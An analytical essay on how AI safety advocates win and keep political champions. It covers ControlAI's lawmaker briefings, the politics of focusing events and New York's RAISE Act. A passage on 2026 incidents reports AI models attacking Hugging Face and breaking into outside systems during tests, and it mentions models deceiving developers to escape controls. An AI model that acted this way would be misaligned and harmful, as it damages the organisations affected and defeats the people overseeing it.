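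In the United States, about one full-time ControlAI staff member briefed 18 members of Congress, and staff in more than 90 offices, over roughly nine months. ControlAI also says it has helped constituents send over 195,000 messages to their representatives. That total may be a poor measure of influence, because in the UK more than 10,000 emails led to an estimated five to ten signatures, or at least 1,000 emails per signature. Constituents' phone calls worked better in the Michigan experiment, but those callers asked for support on a specific vote.

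An earlier American effort counted far fewer allies per meeting because it used a stricter standard. In *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, Orpheus and hath discuss the 50 to 70 meetings Orpheus held with congressional staffers in May and June 2023 while working at the Center for AI Safety. Many staffers found the danger plausible and were glad somebody was working on it, but had no plans to do so themselves. Orpheus counted about four who cared a lot about extinction risk and were in a position to help pass a law. That is 6–8% of the meetings, compared with ControlAI's 48.5%.

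Orpheus thinks most of the trip's value lay in finding these four and starting to work with them, which is activation more than conversion. Staffers also kept asking for a draft bill, which Orpheus didn't have. If British lawmakers are similar, perhaps one signatory in six or seven would be willing and able to do serious work on legislation. The 12 MPs who put their names to NC12 are equal in number to about a quarter of ControlAI's signatories in the Commons, but some of them may never have signed the statement, and co-sponsoring a clause is easier than getting it passed.

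### Bernie Sanders and Andy Burnham

Two far more prominent politicians have taken up the cause. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. In a speech on 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Neither ControlAI's accounts nor the evaluation attributes either man's position to a briefing, although all of these documents that have dates were published before the bill and the speech.

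Sanders's remarks suggest that experts influenced him. In July 2025 he told the news site Gizmodo that he had spoken that day to a very knowledgeable person who feared that humans would lose control of AI. That November he publicly discussed this danger with Hinton. But he had criticised technology billionaires for years, and in October 2025 he published a report warning that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within a decade. So the experts may have given him a new reason for a suspicion he already held.

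Fear of losing votes is a weaker explanation, because Sanders won re-election in 2024 and doesn't face voters again until 2030. He also didn't simply adopt ControlAI's programme. In December 2025 he called for a moratorium on new data centres, which ControlAI says it doesn't support because a moratorium doesn't deal with extinction risk.

Burnham's path is harder to trace. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, before Burnham became prime minister. He had been mayor of Greater Manchester, so he didn't belong to any of the legislatures the campaign was approaching. Officials who heard the briefing may have stayed on and passed the argument to him, though that is speculation.

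The summer's incidents fit the timing better. After them, the government rejected a kill switch in September and sought new powers over AI companies in October, and by the end of November the prime minister was warning about human control. Voters' views could also have been a reason. A YouGov poll that ControlAI commissioned in 2025 found that 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. The order of events isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. Private papers or the recollections of Burnham's advisers might be, if they showed what he thought before the incidents and whom he had listened to.

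### How to measure conversion

ControlAI could test what its briefings of ordinary lawmakers achieve by randomizing their order. It can't brief everyone at once anyway. In Canada, one person briefed about 11 lawmakers a month, and at that rate 100 lawmakers who had agreed to a meeting would take about nine months. ControlAI could choose 50 at random to brief first. Researchers would then compare the two groups after about four and a half months, just before the other 50 began their briefings. Because everyone in the trial would have agreed to a meeting, the two groups should be equally open to the subject.

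The waiting group would need to receive the statement by email, with the same request to sign. Otherwise the trial would measure the effect of asking as well as the effect of the briefing. If 24 of the 50 briefed lawmakers signed, and so did five of the 50 who had only received the email, the briefing's effect would be 38 percentage points rather than 48. A trial of this size would usually detect an effect of 25 points or more.

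Randomising the invitations instead would show the effect on all lawmakers, including those who never reply, but would require a much larger sample. If a tenth of the lawmakers accept, an effect of 38 points on those who attend averages less than four points across everyone invited. Detecting that would take roughly 400 lawmakers in each group, assuming 2% of the uninvited sign anyway. The UK is no longer suitable, because the campaign has already written to every lawmaker there. ControlAI plans to expand to the rest of the G7, and the French parliament, with 925 members, would be large enough.

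An independent polling firm could test whether the briefings changed lawmakers' opinions (conversion) or led those who were already concerned to say so publicly (activation). It could survey the lawmakers before any invitations went out and again after the briefings, without mentioning ControlAI and with only a few questions about AI among many on other subjects.

Some of the waiting group might sign because a briefed colleague persuaded them. Researchers could measure this effect by briefing most members of some randomly chosen parliamentary committees and few members of others, then comparing how often the unbriefed members of each sign. This effect is particularly relevant to ControlAI because colleagues may have persuaded many of its UK signatories.

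The trial should also count actions that take more commitment than a signature, such as sponsoring a bill or voting against the party. These take longer than a few months to appear, so some randomly chosen lawmakers would have to wait a year or more for their briefing. ControlAI might reasonably object to the delay because it thinks the problem is urgent. But ControlAI has one or two staff in each country, so most lawmakers will wait that long anyway.

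## Can a crisis create champions, and can advocates use one?

A crisis can create champions, but it converts opponents less often than it prompts officials who were already worried to act. Advocates can use a crisis to get a law passed if they have a proposal ready and enough officials are willing to adopt it. The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed many politicians, but the most powerful one, President Donald Trump, probably changed his position much less than his statements suggest.

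### How a disaster can move an official

A focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that draws the public's and officials' attention to a problem at the same time. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who asked in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) why officials take up some problems and ignore others. In his account, specialists work on proposals for years, whether or not anyone in power is interested. Occasionally a crisis or an election opens a "policy window", a short period when an advocate can offer a finished proposal for a problem that officials suddenly want to solve.

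The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill followed this pattern closely. The tanker ran aground in Alaska in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Pictures of oil-soaked birds and otters drew wide attention, and Exxon was easy to blame. Public anger made it politically risky to do nothing, and members of Congress who had never thought about tankers now had to tell voters what they would do. Congress had been arguing over oil spill bills since the 1970s, and those drafts largely determined what went into the Oil Pollution Act. Both chambers unanimously approved the final version in August 1990.

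A unanimous vote doesn't mean that everyone had come to believe in the policy. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare summary of his book, Kingdon found that policymakers' personal experiences and powerful public symbols mostly reinforce concerns they already have rather than create new ones. In 2023, for example, President Joe Biden's staff were already working on an executive order about AI when he watched a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as its villain. An aide who watched it with him said it gave him more to worry about.

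Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, is a more plausible example of real conversion. In autumn 2010 her government extended the lives of Germany's nuclear plants by an average of 12 years. Three days after the Fukushima disaster began in Japan in March 2011, she suspended the extension, and in June parliament voted to close every plant by the end of 2022. She told parliament she had accepted the risk because she hadn't believed such an accident would happen in a technologically advanced country.

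Merkel also had electoral reasons. Her party faced a state election in Baden-Württemberg that month and lost control of the state to a coalition led by the Greens. Most Germans remained opposed to nuclear power, so winning votes could explain both why she adopted the new policy and why she kept it. An earlier government of Social Democrats and Greens had passed a phase-out law in 2002, after decades of anti-nuclear protest, so she had a policy ready to adopt. The movement had a lot to do with the options she had after the earthquake.

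### Why some disasters lead to laws and others don't

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He calls them "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will change the agenda. The term also covers disasters that led to no law, which keeps the definition from being circular.

Birkland found that much depends on who has already organised around a problem. The groups and specialists who work on an issue, which he calls a policy community, explain to Congress what a disaster means and what to do about it. The four types of disaster differ roughly as follows:

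| Event | Who had organised beforehand | What tends to follow in Congress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earthquake | Scientists and engineers, with little public support | Debate about research and safer buildings |
| Hurricane | Almost nobody who wanted policy change | Debate about relief and rebuilding |
| Oil spill | Environmental groups, opposed by the oil industry | Debate about blame, liability and tanker safety |
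| Nuclear accident | Anti-nuclear groups, opposed by the nuclear industry | The existing argument, with more attention |

Hurricanes do enormous damage, but without a community pressing for a different policy, Congress mostly pays for repairs. With nuclear accidents, the problem is that both sides are so well organised that each can interpret the accident to fit what it already believed. After a reactor melts down without killing anyone, opponents of nuclear power can say that it nearly caused a catastrophe, and supporters can say that the safety systems worked. Radiation is also invisible, so there is nothing as visible as an otter covered in oil after a spill to settle the argument.

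An event can horrify almost everyone and still lead to little legislation. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. In polls, around nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers. Two senators with top ratings from the National Rifle Association, Joe Manchin and Pat Toomey, wrote a compromise bill to extend the checks. In April 2013 it got 54 of the 60 Senate votes it needed. The shooting had led two unlikely senators to take a risk, but gun owners' groups had organised against the bill, and most of the senators who depended on those groups' support did not change their position.

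The shooting did help make Chris Murphy a champion. He represented the town in the House and was about to enter the Senate. He already favoured gun control but had done little about it until the shooting activated that support. He became one of the Senate's leading advocates on the issue, and in 2022, after another school shooting, he negotiated the first major federal gun safety law in almost thirty years.

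Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin studied many mass shootings in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (2020). They found that state legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting in their state. Republican legislatures passed many more laws that loosened gun restrictions, but the shootings had no significant effect on the laws that Democratic legislatures passed. This fits the political mediation model well, because officials responded to the same kind of event according to their sympathies. Advocates who lack allies in office may therefore find that a disaster helps their opponents.

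### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and more than 100,000 people left the area for several days. The sociologist Edward Walsh (1981) studied the protest that followed and called the accident a "suddenly imposed grievance". It brought in people who had shown no interest in the plant before, so a change in grievances clearly mattered. Many scholars at the time thought that people nearly always have grievances, so differences in money and organisation must explain why some protest and others don't. Walsh challenged that view, but he also thought that groups form more readily when an organised protest movement already exists and can supply them with ideas.

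Later work with the same communities supports both points. Cable, Walsh and Warland (1988) compared activists from four local protest organisations using surveys, newsletters and fieldwork, and found two paths into activism. In two of the communities, recruitment was less likely to follow existing social networks. An accident that frightens a whole town can apparently bring in people no organiser knows, whom movements usually find very hard to recruit.

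Years of protest had unintentionally prepared activists outside Pennsylvania for the Three Mile Island accident. An organiser writing for Waging Nonviolence (2024) describes the Clamshell Alliance, which opposed the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire. Police arrested 18 people at its first act of civil disobedience in 1976 and more than 1,400 the next spring, and about 18,000 people attended a rally in 1978. When the Three Mile Island reactor failed, journalists from around the world phoned the group for comment. In the organiser's view, the accident took the movement's message "to the next level". Organisers tend to credit organising, but reporters plausibly called these activists because their earlier protests had made them well known.

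The protesters had much less success with officials. President Jimmy Carter, who had worked on nuclear submarines, appointed a commission and demanded better safety, but said that the country could not give up nuclear power. The House rejected even a six-month pause in permits for new plants. In a nonbinding referendum in 1982, voters in three counties near the plant opposed restarting its undamaged second reactor by about two to one, but federal regulators allowed the restart in 1985. American utilities stopped ordering new reactors, but orders had already collapsed because of rising costs and slower growth in demand, so neither the accident nor the movement fully explains the halt.

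Appointed regulators in Washington decided on the restart, and local voters could not remove them. The accident had created thousands of activists near the plant, but it did not give them an ally with authority over the restart.

### Preparing for a crisis without causing one

Advocates can prepare for a disaster, though they can't honestly manufacture one. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the case to a possible AI "warning shot", an event in which AI visibly does significant but not catastrophic damage. It recommends influencing the media environment beforehand, perhaps with realistic fiction about AI. This makes sense if people interpret an accident through stories they already know, though Kingdon's finding suggests that fiction works best on people who are already uneasy.

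A finished bill is probably more useful. The congressional staffers Orpheus met in 2023 kept asking for one, and they would have no time to write it in a crisis. The bill needs to suit several possible accidents, because its drafters can't know which one will happen. A rule requiring companies to report serious incidents, for instance, could follow a cyberattack, a failed safety test or a leak.

Advocates can also stage a demonstration, which reveals a danger without doing the damage. In a secret Pentagon exercise in 1997, hackers from the National Security Agency used publicly available tools to break into the military's networks. The next year, after real intrusions had added to the alarm, the Defense Department created a task force to defend those networks. In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a former United Nations weapons inspector, took test tubes to the White House. They held the ingredients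 for a dangerous pathogen, which he had chosen with advice from a chatbot. Biden's executive order that October included measures on screening purchases of synthetic DNA. Casagrande was one of many experts who had warned officials about the danger, so his own effect is uncertain.

Preparing for a crisis raises an ethical problem. An advocate who believes that only an accident will persuade politicians has a reason to want one, though its victims would never have agreed to be used as evidence. Even if a small accident could prevent a much larger one, that would only justify preferring it to the larger accident, not to no accident at all. Having a bill ready in case of disaster is no more wrong than training firefighters.

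The problem is more serious when advocates could prevent the harm themselves. A safety group that finds a dangerous flaw in an AI system should report it at once, even though the group may lose its best chance of getting a law passed. Groups that seem to welcome bad news also make it easier for opponents to accuse them of staging it.

A crisis can also produce bad law, because officials want to act before the public loses interest. In 1991, after several savage dog attacks in Britain, the House of Commons took the Dangerous Dogs Act through all its stages in a single day. The Act banned pit bull terriers and three other types of dog. Owners and police then spent years arguing in court about which dogs counted as pit bulls, and hospital admissions for dog bites rose in later decades. An AI law written in the week after an accident might likewise regulate the particular system involved rather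 than the danger. Having a careful draft in advance reduces this risk, but only if the draft addresses what went wrong, and advocates will be tempted to say it does even when it doesn't.

### What happened after the AI incidents of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic said it would give only selected customers access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at breaking into computer systems. Nobody had been hurt, so this was at most a borderline focusing event. But *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an overview of the research, notes that focusing events can reveal potential future harms as well as current ones.

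On 16 April a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI with executives and academics. Many members worried openly about Mythos, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), an account on the congressman's website. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would set sensible limits in time.

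Most of the other members raised different problems. One Republican asked about AI-generated pornography that used real people's likenesses, and another worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to take lethal military action. A Democrat brought up energy use and the climate. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, praised the industry and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. The announcement had made AI urgent without clarifying the problem, so a policy community still had to supply an answer. The members expressed worry, but the account doesn't describe anyone changing position or promising a bill. Crane's question is best read as a sign that he might be worth briefing.

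The events of the summer were closer to Birkland's definition, because AI systems damaged real organisations or entered their systems. OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests after a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic disclosed these cases between 30 July and 9 September. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had done similar things.

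The most striking public reaction in the United States came from executives. On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on companies and governments to slow AI development. He cited the attack on Hugging Face and warned that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk said they agreed.

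Under Young and Schwartz's mechanism, some officials should have given way at this point, since powerful companies that might have fought regulation were now asking for it. The Republican leadership instead resisted. MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) reports that on 13 September the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that rushing to regulate AI in an emergency session would lose the race with China. He wanted companies to lead on safety instead. Either Johnson had objections of his own, or the companies that still opposed regulation mattered more to him. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips AI developers use, may have been one of those companies, since its chief executive called the risks overblown.

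Opponents also offered a rival interpretation of the incidents, as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump, and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season. Sacks also argued that the companies feared lawsuits and could slow down without anyone's permission. His point about slowing down is harder to dismiss, because an executive who asks the government for restraints could adopt some voluntarily, although a company that slows down alone may fall behind.

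The incidents seem to have had more effect in Britain, where they came before the government's new AI amendment and Burnham's speech on human control.

With the help of AI models, security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. Developers released emergency fixes on 21 October. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) says that the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found that by 26 October, attackers had succeeded only against a researcher's decoy servers.

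Although this outcome was good for the public, it made a poor focusing event because the harm was mostly hypothetical, nobody was obviously to blame, and AI had helped to find the flaws before criminals could use them. A politician could cite the episode as a reason to restrict AI or to use more of it. An official would count as a convert only if they had previously held a different position and cited the flaws when announcing the new one.

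A faster response came in November, to an alleged espionage scandal at Nvidia that strengthened members of Congress who wanted tighter limits on sending AI chips to China. According to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), the Commerce Department issued a rule amid the scandal that would require data centre operators in five countries to get a licence before exporting advanced chips to customers there. The department may have been preparing the rule already. But unlike the summer's incidents, the scandal had an obvious culprit, an established group of China hawks with a familiar remedy, and an administration that already saw AI as a race with China.

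### Did President Trump change his mind?

Trump made a series of statements about AI in the autumn that seem to contradict one another:

| Date in 2026 | What he said or did |
| --- | --- |
| 13 September | Told reporters that "we can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for the warnings |
| 14 September | Called the idea of AI taking over the world a "hoax" and efforts to limit AI a "SICK conspiracy" |
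| 19 September | Announced an "AI Force" and an AI czar, and still called the fears a hoax |
| 4 October | Named the leaders of a "Super Intelligence Force" |
| 9 November (reported) | Told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats |
| 19 November | Told foreign leaders that AI had "some bad elements", but opposed regulation |

Trump had already mentioned guardrails on 13 September, so his remark to CBS was not new, though someone who started reading on 14 September would see a sceptic slowly coming round. He may also have meant something unusual by the word. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his claim that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In the same posts he boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing bad things, and the government had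 temporarily banned one of the company's advanced models.

The task force fits this view too. ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) reports that Trump compared it to the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that two officials of his own administration will lead it, the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that it will consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Consultation gives safety advocates a chance to give their views, but it doesn't oblige companies to do anything.

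His speech on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries in Shenzhen, is harder to interpret because reports of it differ. A Bloomberg story in Business Standard quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust", and a recording would show which word he used. If he said "globalist", he was rejecting international rules, as he had often done, but not necessarily American ones. If he said "robust", he was rejecting strong rules of any kind, less than two weeks after his interview with CBS.

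On either version, the simplest explanation of the whole series is that his position hardly changed. He wanted the president to be free to deal with particular dangers but didn't want lasting rules that might help China. He emphasised the danger or the rules depending on his audience.

Advocates and executives may still have had some effect. According to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), Trump announced the force the week after he met the heads of the largest AI companies. But he had already promised something similar on 19 September, so the idea can't have come from that meeting. He had also met Altman in Dallas shortly before he called the danger a hoax, so access was evidently not enough to persuade him.

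The elections are another possible explanation. The force gave Republican candidates something to point to a month before the vote, when AI had become a political liability. Trump told CBS that he was open to safeguards just after his party had lost both houses of Congress, when he would need Democratic votes to pass almost anything. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026), a Reuters report on the interview, notes that it was unclear what level of safeguards he would accept. In the remarks it quotes, he mentioned China but none of the year's incidents. If he had really changed his mind, he would probably have said why, as Merkel did.

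His later conduct should help distinguish these explanations. If he was only reacting to the news, the force will be busy after each incident and do little in between. If he was positioning his party for the midterms, he has less reason to continue now that they are over, since the Constitution bars him from running for president again. He might still offer the Democrats a weak AI bill in exchange for something he wants more.

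The best evidence that the president had converted would be a decision that sacrificed something he values, such as signing a law that required American companies to delay a dangerous model while Chinese companies faced no such rule. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 could test him by passing such a law. A veto would suggest that he had never been an ally. If he signed it, safety advocates would still need to watch whether his administration enforced it against a company he liked.

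## Do officials gained this way stay loyal and deliver?

Many of these officials stay friendly but deliver less than the movement hoped, and some fall short because they lack power, not because they changed their minds. The legislators who wrote New York's main AI safety law, for example, never abandoned it, but they lost its strongest provisions because the law also needed the governor's signature.

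### Why an ally may drift

Officials who want higher office have to please a larger electorate and richer donors than they did when first elected. Engler and Engler, in *Can movements keep politicians from inevitably selling out?*, describe other pressures in Washington. Party leaders control committee seats and expect members to raise money for the party. Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, said that leaders told new members the committees "all have prices". Steve Israel, then a Democratic congressman, said the time he spent fundraising rose from an hour or two a day to as many as four after the Supreme Court loosened the rules on election spending in 2010.

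Rival donors can also frighten an ally without spending anything. Bernie Sanders recalled colleagues who liked his proposal to break up the largest banks but wouldn't vote for it, because they expected Wall Street to put millions into their opponents' campaigns.

These are politicians' own accounts, and a legislator who never wanted to break up the banks has a motive to blame Wall Street. The study of close House elections found that electoral pressure hardly changed how members voted overall. If that is right, some officials who seem to have betrayed a movement never shared its aims, and the movement made a mistake in supporting them.

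A whole party can also neglect a movement. The political scientist Paul Frymer calls this "capture" in *Uneasy Alliances* (1999). A party captures a group when the group votes for it overwhelmingly and the other party makes no serious effort to win those votes, so the party's leaders can take the group for granted. Frymer's main example is Black Americans, whom Democratic leaders often avoided courting openly for fear of losing white swing voters. A group may vote for the same party every time because it gets what it wants, so proving capture requires evidence that the party ignores the group's demands.

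The Anti-Saloon League avoided capture by one party because its voters would support either. AI safety groups have tried to do the same with money, but most of the Republicans that Public First supported in 2026 lost. If Republican leaders stop competing for these groups' support, Democrats will have less reason to do anything difficult for them. But donors can withhold money more easily than voters can change parties.

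### Can movements hold officials to account?

Many organisers on the American left think allies drift because movements leave them alone after the election. Maurice Mitchell of the Working Families Party said that activists "drop them off in city hall like we're dropping them off at daycare". The proposed remedy is "co-governance", in which a movement and the officials it helped elect plan strategy together throughout their terms. Engler and Engler's *Movements are vying for political power* traces the idea's recent popularity to People's Action, a network of community groups that began discussing it in 2017.

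The network claims some credit for electing more than 400 officials, but its former director, George Goehl, said that electing serious progressives achieved little at first. It now trains candidates before they run and asks them how they would govern with the movement. In theory, this should help officials resist several of the pressures in Washington. Volunteers and small donations make officials less dependent on party leaders and lobbyists, and like-minded colleagues make it easier to defy those leaders and lobbyists.

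The evidence that co-governance works is thin and consists mostly of organisers' testimony. A Chicago group asked politicians to log the time they spent with lobbyists and to give community and labour groups at least as much time. One of the group's founders admits that nobody enforced this. Engler and Engler call co-governance "devilishly hard" to practise, and they don't compare officials who tried it with similar officials who didn't.

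Better evidence comes from participatory budgeting, a related practice in which residents decide how to spend part of a city's budget. The economist Sónia Gonçalves found in 2014 that Brazilian municipalities that adopted it spent more of their budgets on health and sanitation and had lower infant mortality. But those residents had a formal share of power, while American co-governance relies on an official's promise. Even formal power can be temporary, as in Porto Alegre, which began the practice in 1989 and suspended it in 2017 after rivals of the party that created it had won office.

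### Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte

Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who was the first sitting legislator to sign a statement on extinction from AI, seemed less eager to regulate AI within a year. In 2023 he called for regulation and said AI "freaked" him out. By 2024 he co-chaired the House task force on AI, and he told Politico that before legislating he would need to know what specific harm a law was meant to stop. Politico attributed the change in Congress to a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the billionaire Charles Koch. Jay Obernolte, the task force's Republican chair, had talked with IBM and its allies for months. He called licences for advanced AI "the wrong path" and said his colleagues had become more realistic about the danger.

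Lobbying may have caused this, but Lieu's new job could also explain it. The co-chair of a bipartisan task force has to say what a law would forbid, which someone writing an article about a danger can leave vague. His question was reasonable, and advocates with a detailed answer might have kept his support.

Both men have kept working on AI policy. In December 2025 House Democrats made Lieu a co-chair of their commission on AI, but his appointment doesn't establish whether he again thinks strong legislation is urgent. His party will control the House from January 2027, so his choice of bills should soon make his position clearer. Obernolte may have moved further. *The Frontier Act*, a bill text from the House, would set federal rules on reporting dangerous AI incidents. Its file name appears to abbreviate his surname, so he may have requested the draft. Even if he did, he may not have changed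 his mind, because a legislator can oppose licences and still support incident reporting.

### Losing allies at an election

Loyal allies can still lose elections. The Conservative Environment Network, a group of British Conservatives who support environmental policies, had over 130 MPs at its peak and 49 after the 2024 general election. lgonza and a co-author treat this fall of more than 60% as a sign that organising within a single party is fragile.

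The network kept its share of the party's MPs, however. It included about 37% of Conservative MPs at its peak and about 40% after the 2024 election, when it had 49 of the party's 121. Voters were rejecting Conservatives in general, and the network's MPs lost seats along with the rest. But the network did not control party policy. In October 2025 the party's leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act.

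ControlAI has signatories in several parties, which protects it from one party's collapse but not from turnover. More than half of the MPs elected in 2024 were new to Parliament. If half of ControlAI's roughly 46 MP signatories left Parliament at the next election, the campaign would need about eight months to replace them at its past rate.

### Measuring a champion

Advocates need to know whether their allies are still active, and counting votes is little help when few bills reach a vote. In 2010 David Devlin-Foltz and Lisa Molinaro of the Aspen Institute proposed measuring "champion-ness", which means scoring what officials do for a cause over time. Aspen's evaluators developed the method with CARE, an anti-poverty charity that takes members of Congress to see its projects abroad. CARE's *Advocacy Scorecards* (2021) sorts officials' actions into three levels:

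- **Demonstrating interest**, such as asking for information or visiting a project.
- **Promoting awareness**, such as giving interviews or recruiting colleagues for a visit.
- **Advocating better policy**, such as drafting legislation or personally lobbying colleagues.

Aylward explains in *Week 45* that each kind of action earns one to five points, which staff multiply by the number of times the official does it. The scores can also help revive an ally's interest. One congresswoman was very active after a trip with CARE, but then her activity fell. CARE showed her chief of staff a chart of the decline, and the congresswoman later co-sponsored a relevant bill. This is one story, told by CARE itself, but it suggests that some allies become less active because nobody reminds them.

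Suppose the method gives one point for a signature, two for a press interview, three for co-sponsoring legislation and five for drafting a bill. Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, signed ControlAI's statement and co-sponsored the kill switch amendment, NC12, so he scores four, just enough for the third level. Alex Bores scores higher, with five for drafting the RAISE Act and two for each interview in which he defended it.

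But Bores would earn another five points for the amendment he introduced in January 2026, which weakened his own law. Itad, an evaluation consultancy, notes that most such frameworks rate what champions do but not what their actions lead to. They also leave out the political risk to the official. Swayne, who sits in opposition, risked little by co-sponsoring an amendment the government disliked, while Bores attracted millions of dollars in attack ads.

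A rising score also doesn't prove that the advocates caused the increase. CARE's guide acknowledges this but also describes one congresswoman's scorecard as clear proof that CARE's work "paid off".

### How the RAISE Act changed

Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the RAISE Act in New York in 2025. An early draft published by the New York State Senate would have required large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and protected employees who reported dangers. The text the legislature passed in June, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), contains neither provision. Legislators made these cuts before the governor rewrote the bill, although Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes them to the governor's rewrite. In New York a bill's sponsor normally makes such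 changes, so Bores and Gounardes probably gave up the two provisions to win votes.

Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to sign or veto the bill. In December she proposed replacing the whole text with California's weaker law, SB 53, almost word for word, according to Issie Lapowsky (2025), writing for the news site Transformer. She signed the original bill on 19 December, on the condition that legislators amend it in the new year.

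| Provision | Early draft | Passed in June 2025 | Final law, March 2026 | Who weakened it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly outside audit | Required | None | None | Legislature |
| Whistleblower section | Included | None | None | Legislature |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | No ban | Governor |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | Same | $1 million, then $3 million | Governor |
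| Developers with the main duties | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing | Same | Those with revenue over $500 million a year | Governor |
| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training | Report if it shows increased danger | Same | Report only if it causes death or injury | Governor |

The last change matters because a stolen model could be dangerous long before it hurts anyone. Under the amended text published by the New York State Senate, developers must still report a model that deceives them to escape their controls in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe, even if nobody has been hurt. Apart from that exception, San Francisco Public Press is right that the amendment turned an early warning system into a record of past disasters. *The Frontier Act* lists almost the same incidents but does not require death or injury for stolen weights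 or loss of control, so Congress could restore what New York removed.

The sponsors did win some things back. Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, as in California, and the sponsors got this down to 72 hours. They also won a new state office that can write further rules, which California's law lacks. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) quotes Bores as saying they had proved that SB 53 "is not the ceiling on AI safety".

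### Why the governor's consent mattered

It isn't clear why Hochul weakened the bill. The super PAC Leading the Future released an advertisement against Bores in the same week as her proposal, many months before his primary, and one of Lapowsky's sources thought the super PAC had scared her. Investors and lobbyists who opposed the bill were also helping her raise money for re-election, but Bores co-hosted an event that brought in nearly $250,000. The American Prospect reports suspicions that she delayed her decision so that she could collect donations from both sides. Her spokesperson said that donations did not affect her decisions.

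Lapowsky's sources also said her proposal went further than New York's own technology lobby had asked. She may have feared the national super PAC, or she may simply have wanted the same rules as California.

The sponsors could have kept the stronger law only if the legislature had not passed the amendment. But Hochul had signed the original only because they promised to change it, and a governor who couldn't trust such promises would probably veto more of their bills. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, she signed the amendment on 27 March. The original was due to take effect 90 days after its own signing, so the stronger version should have been in effect for about eight days.

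Bores and Gounardes could write a bill, find votes for it and bargain over its wording, but they couldn't make the governor agree. Their opponents needed to influence only her. California's Scott Wiener had the same problem in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his stronger AI safety bill, SB 1047. In Britain, Alex Sobel withdrew NC12 without a vote because the government opposed it.

A committee chair can have similar power. In 1957 Howard Smith, a segregationist from Virginia who chaired the House Rules Committee, delayed a civil rights bill by leaving Washington, supposedly to inspect a barn that had burned down. Most of the House supported the bill, which became law that September, but Smith's committee could not send it to the floor until he returned.

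Hochul may still strengthen the New York law. In September she said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Gounardes also plans to try to restore what the sponsors lost. He will probably have to do so without Bores, who lost a race for Congress to Micah Lasher and whose Assembly term ends as the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.
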